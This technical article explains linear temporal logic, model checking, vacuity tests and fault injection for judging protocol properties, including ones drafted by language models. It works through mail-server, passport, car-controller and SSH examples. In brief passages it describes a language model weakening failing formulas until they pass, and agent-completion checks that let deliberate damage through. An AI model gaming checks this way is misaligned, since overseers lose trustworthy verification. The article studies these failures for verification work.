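# Using language models to write temporal logic properties for checking protocols

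## LTL properties and how a model checker tests them

A protocol is a set of rules that computers follow to exchange messages, for example to open a connection, prove an identity or agree on a key. Mistakes in protocols can stay hidden for years because they often appear only after an unusual sequence of events, such as a message arriving twice or an attacker answering in someone else's name. Model checking looks for these mistakes automatically. An engineer describes the protocol as a state machine (the model) and writes a rule that every run of the machine should obey. A program called a model checker then searches all the runs for one that breaks the rule. Engineers often write the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs.

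Someone has to write that rule first, because few protocols come with their rules in logical form. In *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols*, Von Hippel (2025) observes that the state machines in internet standards are informal and may contain omissions or mistakes, and that the standards rarely state explicitly which properties those machines should satisfy. Language models can now draft the missing formulas from standards, requirements and code, but a formula can be grammatical, pass the checker and still express a different rule from the one its author intended. Understanding how this happens requires knowing what LTL formulas mean and what a checker does with them.

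### Traces and operators

An atomic proposition is a yes-or-no fact about one step of a run. For a client that sends requests to a server, two propositions will do: *req* (the client is waiting for a reply) and *ack* (the reply arrives). A trace records one run as an infinite sequence of steps, each with the set of propositions that are true there. In the trace

{ }, {req}, {req}, {ack}, { }, { }, …

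nothing happens at position 0, the client waits at positions 1 and 2, the reply comes at position 3, and then all is quiet forever.

LTL formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies), and with operators that refer to other positions of the trace. A formula is true or false at each position, and a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. In the table, *p* and *q* may be propositions or whole formulas.

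| Formula | Reading | True at position *t* exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p is true at t + 1 |
| F p | eventually p | p is true at some k ≥ t |
| G p | always p | p is true at every k ≥ t |
| p U q | p until q | q is true at some k ≥ t, and p is true at every j with t ≤ j < k |
| p W q | p weak until q | p U q is true at t, or G p is true at t |
| O p | once p | p is true at some k with 0 ≤ k ≤ t |
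| p S q | p since q | q is true at some k with 0 ≤ k ≤ t, and p is true at every j with k < j ≤ t |

So G(req → F ack) means that whenever the client is waiting, a reply arrives at that step or later. The trace above satisfies it. Positions in the trace give only the order of events. As *From Automata Learning to Model Checking* (2025) points out, "temporal" here does not mean "timed", and plain LTL cannot express "within five seconds".

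U and W are easy to confuse. Both ¬ack U req and ¬ack W req rule out a reply before the first request, but U also requires that a request eventually comes. A run with no requests or replies violates the first formula but satisfies the second, and most people who write "no reply before a request" would accept such a run.

### Looking backwards

The last two rows of the table involve past operators, which look back along the trace. In *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA*, Lidell and Piterman (2026) recall older results showing that every formula with past operators has a counterpart without them that agrees with it at position 0, but that formulas with past operators can be exponentially shorter.

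Security rules show why people want them anyway. Such rules tend to have the form "this may happen only if that has happened", which is a condition on history. Take the rule that a server may use a key only if someone has issued the key and nobody has revoked it since. With S, the formula follows the English almost word for word:

G(use → (¬revoke S issue))

Without past operators the same rule needs two clauses, one for the time before the first issue and one for the time after each revocation:

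(¬use W issue) ∧ G(revoke → (¬use W issue))

The two formulas accept the same traces, but seeing this takes effort, and a writer could easily forget the second clause. Past formulas also suit monitoring a live system because their truth depends only on what the monitor has observed so far, as Ulus (2026) explains in *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future*.

The operator O is weaker than it may look. The formula G(ack → O req) requires only one request, in the same step as the first reply or earlier. After that, the server can send any number of unprompted replies without violating the formula.

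Papers differ on whether the past includes the present step. Lidell and Piterman include it, as the table does, so their operator H ("historically") covers the current position as well as earlier ones. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, use an H that covers only the earlier positions. A formula copied from one convention to the other can be off by one step.

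### Safety, liveness and invariants

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Automated Channel Fault Analysis with Tofu* (Ginesin, von Hippel and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) adds a more useful distinction, based on the evidence needed to show a violation. If a trace violates a safety property, some finite prefix already contains the violation, and nothing later can repair it. For a liveness property, every finite prefix can still be extended to a trace that satisfies it. A client that has waited a million steps for a reply may still receive it at the next step, so only an infinite trace can violate G(req → F ack), the property that every request is eventually acknowledged.

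An invariant, the simplest kind of safety property, is a condition that must hold in every reachable state. In LTL it has the form G p, where p contains no temporal operators. For example, G ¬(req ∧ ack) means that the client is never both waiting and answered. To test an invariant, a checker only has to evaluate p in each reachable state. Many engineers therefore prefer to work with invariants, for instance when using TLC, the checker for the specification language TLA+. They can often turn a past-time rule into an invariant by adding a variable to the model that records past events. If a flag *requested* becomes true at the first request and stays true, then G(ack → O req) can be rewritten as the invariant G(ack → requested).

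Some formulas combine safety and liveness. For example, p U q is equivalent to (p W q) ∧ F q, where p W q is a safety property and F q is a liveness property.

### How the checker searches

Here is a complete model of the client and server, with three states.

| State | Propositions true there | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| idle (start) | none | idle, waiting |
| waiting | req | waiting, answered |
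| answered | ack | idle |

The step from *waiting* back to *waiting* stands for a lost message, after which the client tries again. The model checker tests whether every run satisfies G(req → F ack).

This machine has infinitely many runs, so the checker cannot try them one by one. It first negates the formula, which turns a question about all runs into a search for one run that violates it. The negation is F(req ∧ G ¬ack), which means that at some point the client is waiting and no reply comes from then on.

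Next the checker translates the negated formula into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite machine that reads a trace step by step and accepts it if some way of reading it passes through an accepting location infinitely often. In the worst case the automaton is exponentially larger than the formula. Here two locations are enough:

- A, the starting location. On any step the automaton may stay in A. On a step with *req* and without *ack*, it may instead move to B.
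- B, the accepting location. The automaton stays in B on every step without *ack*. On a step with *ack* it has no move, and that attempt ends.

Moving to B means guessing that this request will never get its reply. If the reply comes, the guess was wrong and cannot lead to acceptance.

The checker then combines the model and the automaton into a product, whose states are pairs such as (idle, A). In each step, the model takes one of its transitions and the automaton reads the propositions of the state the model is leaving. From (idle, A) the product can reach (waiting, A), and from there (answered, A), (waiting, B) and (answered, B). (answered, B) is a dead end because B has no move on *ack*. But (waiting, B) can step back to itself when the model loses another message and the automaton reads another step without a reply.

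That loop is what the checker is after. A product with finitely many states has an accepting run exactly when some accepting pair is reachable from the start and also reachable from itself. Merz, in *Model Checking*, a tutorial, describes a standard algorithm that interleaves two searches. One explores the product until it finds an accepting pair, and the other looks for a path from that pair back to itself. When it succeeds, the path and the loop together give the counterexample:

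idle, waiting, waiting, waiting, …

The client asks once, and the network loses every message from then on.

Suppose the engineer now deletes the lost-message step from the model. From (waiting, A) the model can then only move to *answered*, so (waiting, B) becomes unreachable and the formula passes. It passes only because the engineer has assumed that the network never loses a message, and the checker's "pass" result does not show this assumption. A more careful engineer would keep the step and add a weaker assumption to the formula as an explicit premise, for example that the network does not lose every retry.

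### What a pass proves

If the search finishes without finding an accepting loop, it proves only that every infinite run of the model, from every starting state, satisfies the formula. The proof depends on a complete search. Merz describes a variant that saves memory by storing only short codes for the visited pairs, but gives up full coverage.

The checker compares only the formula with the model. Its result supports the claim that the protocol is secure only if the formula also expresses what somebody intended to rule out and the model matches the implementation that runs on real machines.

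Merz uses the model checker SPIN to check three formulas against the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which is meant to let two parties, Alice and Bob, convince each other of their identity by exchanging encrypted random numbers. The protocol had been in print for some 17 years when a researcher used a model checker to find a severe flaw in it. Merz's first formula requires that whenever both parties have finished successfully, Alice believes her partner is Bob if and only if Bob believes his partner is Alice. SPIN finds a counterexample in a fraction of a second. Alice starts an honest session with an intruder, who uses her random number to open a session with Bob in her name. The intruder forwards Bob's encrypted reply to Alice, who unwittingly decrypts Bob's number and passes it on, and Bob ends up convinced that he is talking to Alice.

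Merz's second formula holds for this same broken protocol. It requires that if Alice has completed a run with Bob, the intruder has not learned her number. The formula correctly expresses a sensible rule, but it is not the rule this protocol breaks, so an engineer who had written only that formula would have missed the flaw.

All three formulas pass after a repair to the protocol's second message, but Merz warns that this does not prove the protocol correct. The model has three agents. Alice and Bob each take part in one run, and the intruder can store only one message. The model excludes attacks that need several overlapping runs, so no formula could have revealed them.

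The Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2 is a more serious example. Before 2017, researchers had proved its four-way handshake and its encryption secure separately, but nobody had proved the combination secure, and the KRACK attacks of that year exploited how the two interact. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first model detailed enough to detect these attacks. Even a model this detailed does not show whether a given device's code behaves as the model does. Engineers have to test that separately, for example by replaying recorded runs of the real system against the model.

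The gap between intention and formula is the hardest to notice, because no tool reports it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. A similar problem in protocol checking is the vacuous pass. For example, G(req → F ack) passes on any model in which no client sends a request. A simple precaution is to check a formula that should fail, such as G ¬ack. If it passes, no run of the model contains a reply, so something is wrong with the model.

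A failure also needs interpretation. The protocol may be broken, the formula may be too strong, or the counterexample may be an artefact of the model that no real system could produce. The model checker reports a failure with a run that somebody can read. It usually provides nothing to inspect after a pass, so a formula that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strong.

### Comparing two formulas

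When a trusted formula for the same rule exists, one can compare a draft with it exactly by looking at which traces each accepts. Georgescu and colleagues define two formulas as equivalent if they accept the same traces, and one as strictly weaker than the other if it accepts all of the other's traces and some more.

A program can use automata to test whether a draft formula D entails a reference formula R. It checks whether any trace satisfies D ∧ ¬R. If none does, every trace that satisfies D also satisfies R. It then checks R ∧ ¬D to test the other direction. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system for translating English into LTL, runs both tests with the software library Spot, which builds the Büchi automata and checks whether they accept any trace. If neither test finds a trace, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, the accepted trace is an example that satisfies one formula but not the other.

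With G(req → F ack) as the reference formula, four plausible drafts come out like this:

| Draft | Result | A trace that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬(req ∧ G ¬ack) | equivalent | none exists |
| req → F ack | too weak | accepts { }, then {req} forever |
| G(req → X ack) | too strong | rejects {req}, { }, {ack}, then { } forever |
| F ack | both at once | accepts {ack}, {req}, then { } forever; rejects { } forever |

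The second draft differs from the reference only in lacking the G in front, but without it the formula constrains only position 0. The first draft is correct even though it looks nothing like the reference, so comparing formulas as text is a poor way to score them.

The method works only if both formulas use the same propositions with the same meanings. It compares them over all possible traces, so two formulas may differ and still give the same result on a particular model. For example, F ack and G(req → F ack) both fail on the three-state machine above. The method also assumes that the reference formula is correct, and a new protocol usually has no reference formula.

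### Where a language model comes in

A language model can choose which rules are worth checking, name the propositions, write the formula, or build the state machine. Each job allows different errors. The language model may correctly translate an unimportant rule, as with the second Needham–Schroeder formula. If it defines *ack* as "the server sent a reply" when the rule was about the client receiving one, the formula has the right structure but describes the wrong event. It may also use U where the rule needs W, or leave the lost messages out of the state machine. If it does several of these jobs at once, a single misreading can enter both the formula and the state machine, and the checker will then report that the state machine satisfies the formula. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes a similar problem in C programs, where a language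 model given both the requirement and the code may copy a mistake from the code into the specification, so that the faulty program passes.

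## A worked example: no data before login

Suppose a mail server has a single client and three kinds of event: *login* (the server accepts the client's password), *logout* (the client ends the session) and *data* (the server sends mail to the client). At most one event happens per step, and none happens at position 0. The intended rule is that the server sends data only if a login has occurred with no logout since. The rule is simple enough to check by hand, but there are at least six plausible ways to write it wrongly. Four of these six formulas pass on a correct server.

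### The rule in two forms

The rule has the same shape as the earlier one about keys, with login, logout and data in place of issue, revoke and use. Its past form is:

G(data → (¬logout S login))

Its future form is:

(¬data W login) ∧ G(logout → (¬data W login))

Here is a run that breaks the rule. The client logs in, fetches mail and logs out, and then the server sends more mail.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
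|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | none | login | data | logout | data |
| ¬logout S login | false | true | true | false | false |

The server may send data at position 2, where ¬logout S login is true, but not at position 4, so the past form rejects the run. The future form also rejects it, because no data may follow the logout at position 3 until the next login.

The two forms agree on every trace. Suppose first that a trace breaks the future form. Then the server sends data either before any login or after a logout with no login since. In the first case, ¬logout S login is false at the data step because it requires a login. In the second, it is false because a logout has followed every earlier login. The trace therefore breaks the past form too.

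Now suppose that a trace satisfies the future form and that the server sends data at some step. If no logout has happened yet, ¬data W login guarantees an earlier login, and nothing has cancelled it. If there has been a logout, G(logout → (¬data W login)) guarantees a login between the most recent logout and the data, and no later logout cancels it. So ¬logout S login is true at every data step, as the past form requires. Either form can therefore serve as the reference formula.

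### Six wrong drafts on three servers

The correct server keeps a variable, *auth*, which starts as false. A login sets it to true and a logout sets it to false, each taking effect in the same step. The server sends data only while *auth* is true. On this server, *auth* always has the same value as ¬logout S login.

The other two servers contain one error each. In the server with the faulty logout, logging out leaves auth unchanged, so a client who has logged in once can keep fetching mail after logging out. The open server does not check auth before sending, so it can send data before any login.

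The table gives the model checker's verdict on each formula. In the last column, "login, data" is short for the trace { }, {login}, {data}, then { } forever.

| Formula | Correct server | Faulty logout | Open server | Where it differs from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the rule, in either form | pass | fail | fail | nowhere |
| ¬data W login | pass | pass | fail | accepts "login, logout, data" |
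| ¬data U login | fail | fail | fail | rejects { } forever; accepts "login, logout, data" |
| G(data → F login) | fail | fail | fail | rejects "login, data"; accepts "data, login" |
| data → O login | pass | pass | pass | accepts "data" |
| G(badtoken → X ¬data) | pass | pass | pass | accepts "data" |
| G(data → auth) | pass | pass | fail | accepts "login, logout, data" if auth stays true from the login on |

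The draft ¬data W login is a fair translation of "no data before login". Neither mentions logouts, and the formula places no constraints on what happens after the first login. The draft is the future form with one clause missing.

The draft ¬data U login has the same gap, so it is too weak, but it is also too strong because it requires that somebody eventually logs in. On the correct server, the checker reports a failure and returns a run in which nobody ever logs in. On the server with the faulty logout, every counterexample is also a run without a login, so none of them reveals the logout error.

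The correct way to fix this false alarm is to replace U with W and add the clause about logouts. Adding the premise that a login happens, which gives F login → (¬data U login), also removes the false alarm, but the resulting formula is even weaker than ¬data W login. If the server sends data and nobody ever logs in, the premise is false and the formula accepts the run.

The formula G(data → F login) has the order of events backwards. It accepts a run in which the server sends the mail first and the client logs in later. It rejects an ordinary session in which the client logs in, fetches mail and leaves, because no login follows the data.

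The draft `data → O login` lacks a leading `G`, so it applies only to position 0. No event happens there, so `data` is false and every run of every server satisfies the formula.

The formula G(badtoken → X ¬data) requires that the server send no data in the step after a client presents an invalid token. A language model might draft it from a nearby sentence in the server's documentation. The protocol model declares the proposition *badtoken* but has no transition that makes it true, so the formula passes on all three servers.

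G(data → auth) checks the data against auth, the server's own record of the login, rather than against the login itself. If a logout fails to clear auth, the server can still send data afterwards without violating the formula. The formula may still be the most tempting of the six because it is short, it is an invariant, and it is exactly right on the correct server.

An engineer normally has one model, not three, and hopes it is correct. If it is, the engineer sees only the verdicts in the "correct server" column, where the rule and four of the wrong drafts all pass.

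### Vacuity: changing the formula

One way to examine a pass is to make the formula harder to satisfy and run the checker again. If the harder formula also passes, some part of the original did not affect the result. Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa first made the idea precise, and Kupferman and Vardi later generalised it. Ball and Kupferman restate the definition in *Vacuity in Testing*. A subformula does not affect a formula in a model if the model still satisfies the formula no matter how that subformula is changed. A formula passes vacuously if it contains such a subformula.

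It is impossible to try every change to a subformula, but if the subformula occurs only once, it is enough to replace it with the constant that makes the whole formula hardest to satisfy. That constant is *false* if the subformula is under an even number of negations (positive polarity) and *true* if it is under an odd number (negative polarity). Being on the left side of an implication counts as one negation, because a → b means ¬a ∨ b.

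Ball and Kupferman apply this to G(¬req ∨ F ack), which is another way of writing G(req → F ack). Replacing *ack* with false gives G ¬req, and replacing *req* with true gives G F ack. If the model satisfies either of these stronger formulas, the original has passed vacuously. Each replacement requires one more run of the model checker.

On the mail server, this test catches two of the four drafts that pass:

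- In data → O login, replace *login* with false. O false is never true, so the formula shrinks to ¬data at position 0, which every run satisfies. The formula mentions login, but the pass does not depend on it.
- In G(badtoken → X ¬data), *data* has negative polarity, so replace it with true. X ¬true is false at every step, and the formula becomes G ¬badtoken. This passes, and it also names the cause, which is that no run ever contains a bad token.

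The problem with data → O login can be found without a server. The formula is evaluated at position 0, which has no earlier steps, so "a login has happened" means the same there as "a login is happening", and the formula is equivalent to the simpler data → login. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* develops tests of this kind, in which a formula is suspect if it can be simplified without changing its meaning.

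Both drafts are still wrong once the vacuity is removed. Adding the missing G to data → O login gives G(data → O login), which is equivalent to ¬data W login and still allows data after a logout. Adding bad tokens to the model makes it possible for the antecedent of G(badtoken → X ¬data) to be true, but the property may then fail on a correct server, because a client who is already logged in might present a bad token and still be entitled to mail in the next step.

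The formula ¬data W login passes the vacuity test. On the correct server, replacing *login* with false gives G ¬data, which fails because clients who have logged in do receive mail. Replacing *data* with true gives a formula that requires a login at position 0, which also fails. Both propositions affect the verdict, so the correct server does not satisfy the formula vacuously. The draft is still missing a clause, which the test cannot detect because it covers only the clauses that are present.

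G(data → auth) also passes the vacuity check, even on the server with the faulty logout, because the replacements, G ¬data and G auth, both fail there.

When the replacement G ¬data fails on the correct server, the checker returns a run such as "login, data", which satisfies the original rule non-trivially. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025), which uses language models to write security properties for computer chips, includes such runs, called interesting witnesses, in its summary of vacuity theory. The engineer can read the witness after the original rule passes. Here it might prompt them to ask what should happen after the client logs out, though the run contains no logout.

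A model passes a vacuity check if even one run exercises the clause being checked, though most runs may avoid it. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) looks at single runs instead. In a small grid game, an agent must reach a goal, and if it ever visits a square marked *act*, it must later visit one marked *reset*. Two paths satisfy the formula and reach the goal in the same number of moves. One visits both squares, while the other never visits *act*, so the reset clause plays no part in its success.

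#### Repeated subformulas

Replacing a subformula with a constant can mislead when the subformula occurs more than once. For example, G(auth → X(auth ∨ logout)) requires a session to last until a logout. Replacing both occurrences of auth with true makes the formula trivially true, and so does replacing both with false. A test that compares only these two results would call the formula vacuous in auth, even though the formula is about auth. Ankireddy and colleagues quote this test as a shortcut, without restricting it to subformulas that occur once.

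*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) discusses a later definition by Armoni and colleagues that handles such cases. It replaces the subformula with a new proposition that may take any value at any step. The new proposition could be true at one step and false at the next with no logout, so the changed formula fails and the test correctly shows that auth matters. The future form of the mail rule also repeats *data* and *login*, but each has the same polarity everywhere, so substituting constants still gives the right answer.

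#### How often a vacuous pass matters

Ball and Kupferman quote the IBM group as finding that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. However, *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem. It adds that some definitions of vacuity make detection slow, so a user may wait a long time for results of no interest.

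A vacuous pass can be harmless. Suppose the engineer keeps the mail server model small by letting each run contain only one login, some mail and one logout. Nobody logs in again after the logout, so the clause G(logout → (¬data W login)) passes even with *login* replaced by false. The test reports a vacuous pass, but the formula is correct and the engineer simplified the model on purpose. The report is still useful because it shows that checking this model doesn't cover a second login.

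### Fault injection: changing the server

The opposite approach is to keep the formula and add a known error to the model. The engineer then runs the checker again and expects the formula to fail. If it still passes, it does not constrain whatever the error changed. Ball and Kupferman describe the two approaches as complementary. *A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance* (Kupferman, Li and Seshia, 2008) treats both as "mutations", small changes to either the specification or the system.

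Each of the two broken mail servers contains an injected fault. ¬data W login fails on the open server, so an engineer who tried only that fault would conclude that the draft works. But the formula passes on the server with the faulty logout, because it does not constrain what a logout does. For a rule of the form "this may happen only after that", a sensible minimum is one fault for each event the rule mentions, which here means one in the login check and one in the logout.

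*DafnyCert* (2026) uses the same idea to prove that a specification is weak. It alters a program written in Dafny, a language with built-in verification, and looks for a version that still meets the specification but gives a different output on some permitted input. The faulty logout similarly shows that ¬data W login is weak, because the server still satisfies the formula but sends mail when the correct server would refuse.

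That criterion suits a specification meant to determine a program's output completely. A single protocol rule deliberately allows many different behaviors. A server that never sends any mail satisfies the correct rule but behaves very differently from the correct server, and this does not make the rule wrong. (The vacuity test does flag that server, because G ¬data passes on it.) For an LTL rule, the injected fault has to be something the rule is supposed to forbid, so somebody has to decide what the rule should forbid.

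#### Faults that survive

A formula that still passes after fault injection may not be flawed, because some faults change nothing that matters. *K-ESBMC* (2026), which concerns programs for industrial controllers, checks whether each of 60 injected faults changes the program's observable behaviour and whether it changes the verdict on any of the program's safety properties. Only a fault that changes behaviour without changing a verdict can count against the properties.

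Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, used fault injection to test properties that a language model had written for seven hardware designs. In each round they injected 20 faults and measured the share that made a property fail, excluding faults that left the design meaningless. If the share was below 85%, they showed the model the faults that no property had caught and asked for stronger properties. Six of the seven designs reached between 90% and 100% in their best round.

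The exception was a memory controller, which scored 36.8% after four rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to faults in its timing settings, which had no visible effect within the limited number of steps the checker explored. Some faults in other designs also went undetected, such as changes to delay annotations that the checker ignores or to code that was switched off. A low score therefore does not prove the properties are weak.

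A high score can also mislead, because it measures how well the properties detect departures from the current design, which may be wrong. The language model had access to the design's code when it wrote the first properties. If it had copied an existing mistake from the code into a property, that property would still fail on many injected faults, because those faults change the behaviour the property describes.

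The score also depends on the set of faults. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, tested the automatic checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. After they repaired the checks, none of 209 deliberate acts of damage got through. But the repairs fitted the faults the researchers already knew about, and when they tried a new kind of damage without changing the checks again, the checks wrongly accepted 23.3% of the cases.

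#### When the expected value moves with the fault

G(data → auth) belongs to a wider class of faulty tests. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, studied tests that take their expected value from the system they check. In one example, a test checks the width of the racetrack-shaped holding pattern that aircraft fly in an air traffic simulator. An injected fault lowered a speed from 230 to 200 knots and made the pattern 24% narrower, far outside the 6% tolerance. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the same wrong speed.

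When Canedo instead took the expected value from published flight procedures, the test caught 8 more of the 46 faults injected into that part of the simulator. After the opposite change, a sound test elsewhere caught 4 fewer of 19. The figures come from a single simulator, but the mechanism is general. Canedo also notes that such checks pass vacuity tests, as G(data → auth) did.

The formula G(data → auth) catches the open server's error because that error is in the code that sends mail, and auth still records logins correctly. It misses the faulty logout because that error is in the code that maintains auth.

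There are two simple repairs. The engineer can keep G(data → auth) and add a formula that tests the record itself:

G(auth → (¬logout S login))

Together the two formulas imply the rule, and the added formula fails on the server with the faulty logout. Alternatively, the engineer can add a variable, *loggedin*, to the model. Login events set it, logout events clear it, and the server's own code cannot change it. The invariant G(data → loggedin) then gives the right verdict on all three servers.

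### Why weak drafts are harder to notice

If the protocol model contains a run that an overly strong formula wrongly rejects, the checker returns that run as a counterexample. For ¬data U login, the counterexample is a server that sits idle because nobody logs in. Most engineers wouldn't call that a security flaw, so they would look at the formula again. Ankireddy and colleagues treat each failed property as a sign that either the language model wrote it incorrectly or the chip has a bug, so someone needs to look in either case.

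A formula that is too weak accepts some run it should reject. If the server is correct, that run never occurs, so the weakness has no effect yet. If the server has a bug that produces that run, the checker doesn't report it because the formula accepts it. The engineer sees the same "pass" in both cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that with the defective checks in their study, the system reports success and "nothing complains". They found 47 such checks in shipped code that had passed review. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, likewise warn that an incomplete specification can create unwarranted confidence in a program.

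An overly strong formula can also go unnoticed if the model lacks the runs it wrongly rejects. If the engineer builds a client that always logs in at position 1, ¬data U login passes on the correct server, and nobody sees the unwanted requirement until someone builds a more realistic client. An overly strong premise is worse, because it weakens the whole formula. The premise F login did this by making the formula true on every run without a login.

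An engineer who is tired of false alarms may also weaken a formula until it passes, and so may a language model that is given each counterexample and asked to fix the draft. A loop that revises only the formulas that fail would keep revising ¬data U login and G(data → F login) on the correct server, but would accept data → O login at the first attempt. The loop that Krishnamurthy and colleagues built also sends properties back to be strengthened when they fail to detect a fault.

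## Authentication properties written once by experts

Three of the six incorrect mail-server drafts had errors in their temporal operators. One way to avoid such errors is to have an expert write a general formula once, using propositions such as "authenticated" and "access succeeded", and reuse it across protocols. For each protocol, an engineer who knows it defines what the propositions mean.

*Learn, Check, Test* (Marksteiner, Sjödin and Sirjani, 2025), which also appeared as *From Automata Learning to Model Checking*, does this for four security rules, checking the same four formulas on passports and on a car's control unit. The method doesn't need source code or a hand-built model, because it learns the state machine from the device itself.

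### Learning the state machine

The learning produces a Mealy machine, a state machine in which every transition has an input and an output. For a passport chip, the input is a command from the reader and the output is the chip's status code.

A program called the learner sends the device sequences of commands and records the answers. If the device answers all the learner's later commands the same way after two different sequences, the learner assumes that both lead to the same state. Once it has a complete hypothesis, it tests it with long random sequences. If any answer differs from the prediction, the learner refines the hypothesis and tests again. For the passports, the final hypothesis had to correctly predict the answers to 150 random sequences of 40 to 50 commands. It had six states, and the car controller's had eight.

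In *Model Learning and Model Checking of SSH Implementations* (2017), Fiterău-Broştean, Lenaerts and colleagues used the same method on servers for SSH, the remote-login protocol. They note that a finite number of tests cannot rule out undiscovered behaviour. The learner also tries only the commands on its list, so a backdoor that needs some other command will not appear in the model.

### What the engineer supplies

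Nothing in a Mealy machine marks a state as "authenticated". The engineer adds this with a table that Marksteiner and colleagues call a context-based proposition map. It does the grounding: it ties each proposition in the formulas to particular commands and answers. These are the main entries for passports:

| Proposition | Becomes true when | Becomes false when |
|---|---|---|
| AUTH (authenticated) | the reader completes basic access control | a file selection or a read fails, or the reader selects the passport application again |
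| PROT (protected area) | the reader selects the passport application | never |
| ACCESSOK | a file selection succeeds | the next step begins |
| UREADOK | an unencrypted read succeeds | the next step begins |
| INVKEYOK | an encrypted command with an old or wrong key succeeds | the next step begins |

In basic access control, the reader derives a key from the passport number, the expiry date and the holder's date of birth.

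A program uses the map to label the learned machine. For AUTH, it finds every transition on which basic access control succeeds and labels the state it leads to. It then carries the label forward along all transitions except those that end authentication, until no new state receives it. The last three propositions each describe a momentary success, so the program inserts an extra state in the middle of the transition and makes the proposition true only there. Finally, it translates the labelled machine into Rebeca, a modelling language with its own LTL checker, and confirms that the translation behaves like the learned machine.

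### The four formulas

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| P1, authentication | G(¬AUTH ∧ PROT → ¬ACCESSOK) |
| P2, confidentiality | G(PROT → ¬UREADOK) |
| P3, privilege levels | G((PRIV → AUTH) ∧ (¬PRIV ∧ CRIT → ¬ACCESSOK)) |
| P4, key validity | G ¬INVKEYOK |

CRIT stands for resources that need extra protection, such as biometric data, and PRIV for the stronger authentication that unlocks them.

In P1, the outer G applies the rest of the formula to every step of every run. The part before the arrow limits the rule to steps where nobody has authenticated (¬AUTH) and the protected area is open (PROT). Both conditions have to hold because ∧ binds more tightly than the arrow. At such steps, no access may succeed (¬ACCESSOK). An equivalent formula is G(PROT ∧ ACCESSOK → AUTH).

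All four formulas in the table are invariants, and their only temporal operator is G, so there is little chance of misplacing an operator. But the rule "authentication must come first" depends on what happened earlier, and that history is now encoded in the map's entries for when AUTH begins and ends.

An engineer can therefore make P1 useless without changing its formula. On the passport, a failed read takes the chip from the authenticated state back to the state before authentication. Suppose the engineer forgets that a failed selection or read ends AUTH. The program then carries the AUTH label back along that transition, so every state inside the passport application counts as authenticated. P1 would pass even if the chip let anyone select files there. A vacuity check would reveal this mistake, because the stronger formula G ¬(¬AUTH ∧ PROT) would pass too.

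### Passports

Marksteiner and colleagues tested two Austrian passports, one current and one expired. Compiling the model took about 15 seconds and checking it took about 4.5 seconds. All four formulas passed. In the learned machine, reads inside the passport application succeed only if they are encrypted and come after authentication, which supports P1 and P2. Commands with an old or wrong key failed and ended the authentication, as P4 requires.

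The pass for P3 means less because the researchers had no implementation of the stronger authentication, and their property file sets both PRIV and CRIT to false, which makes P3 true of any model. The real evidence is that the learner never managed to select the sensitive biometric files.

### A car's control unit

The second device was a control unit from a European supplier in a Chinese manufacturer's car. It uses Unified Diagnostic Services, the protocol workshops use to read fault codes or install new software. AUTH becomes true when the tester answers the control unit's challenge with the right key. For the protected access in P1, the researchers chose a harmless routine that normally runs before a software update.

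P1 passed and P4 failed. In a state where the tester had already authenticated, the controller accepted a wrong key and reported success. The researchers knew of this flaw from earlier work, so they skipped the usual last step of replaying the counterexample on the device.

They also report that the controller does not meet the confidentiality rule. The checker did not find this; they inferred it from the lack of encryption on the car's internal network. P2 could not have failed under their map, because PROT is true only at a step where the update routine succeeds, UREADOK is true only at a step where a read succeeds, and these are never the same step. P3 has the same defect, because its map sets CRIT when a software download begins and ACCESSOK when the update routine succeeds. The researchers count P3 as holding because they could not start a download at their access level. That is a sensible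 reading of the learned machine, but checking the formula adds no evidence for it.

So only two of the four formulas could have failed on the controller, and one of them did. Fault injection would have revealed that the other two hold no matter how the controller's answers are changed. Marksteiner and colleagues say that the correctness of the map is outside the scope of their work and depends on whoever writes it.

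### Labels on states and labels on runs

Even with a correct map, P1 can miss some faults. The program labels states, so AUTH means "some login leads to this state", which is weaker than "a login has happened in this run". Suppose a faulty device has a command that skips the login and leads straight into the normal logged-in state. P1 passes because honest logins also lead to that state, so it already has the label AUTH. P1 would also pass on the mail server with the faulty logout. It does catch a device that grants access in a state no login leads to, which is probably the more common mistake.

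Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues avoided this gap in their work on SSH. Their authentication formula, slightly simplified, is

G(channel opened → (¬login failed S login succeeded))

The S operator refers to earlier steps in the run, so a run that skips the login violates the formula whatever state it ends in. All three tested servers satisfied the formula.

Their formulas fit only SSH, and even there they had to adjust the propositions for one server. Because that server held back its replies while renewing encryption keys, they replaced "the server reported a successful login" with "the client sent valid credentials", although a server could receive valid credentials and still refuse them. A general formula that uses S could combine the strengths of both approaches, with a map that supplies only the events *login*, *logout* and *access* and leaves the history to the formula.

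### A catalogue of patterns

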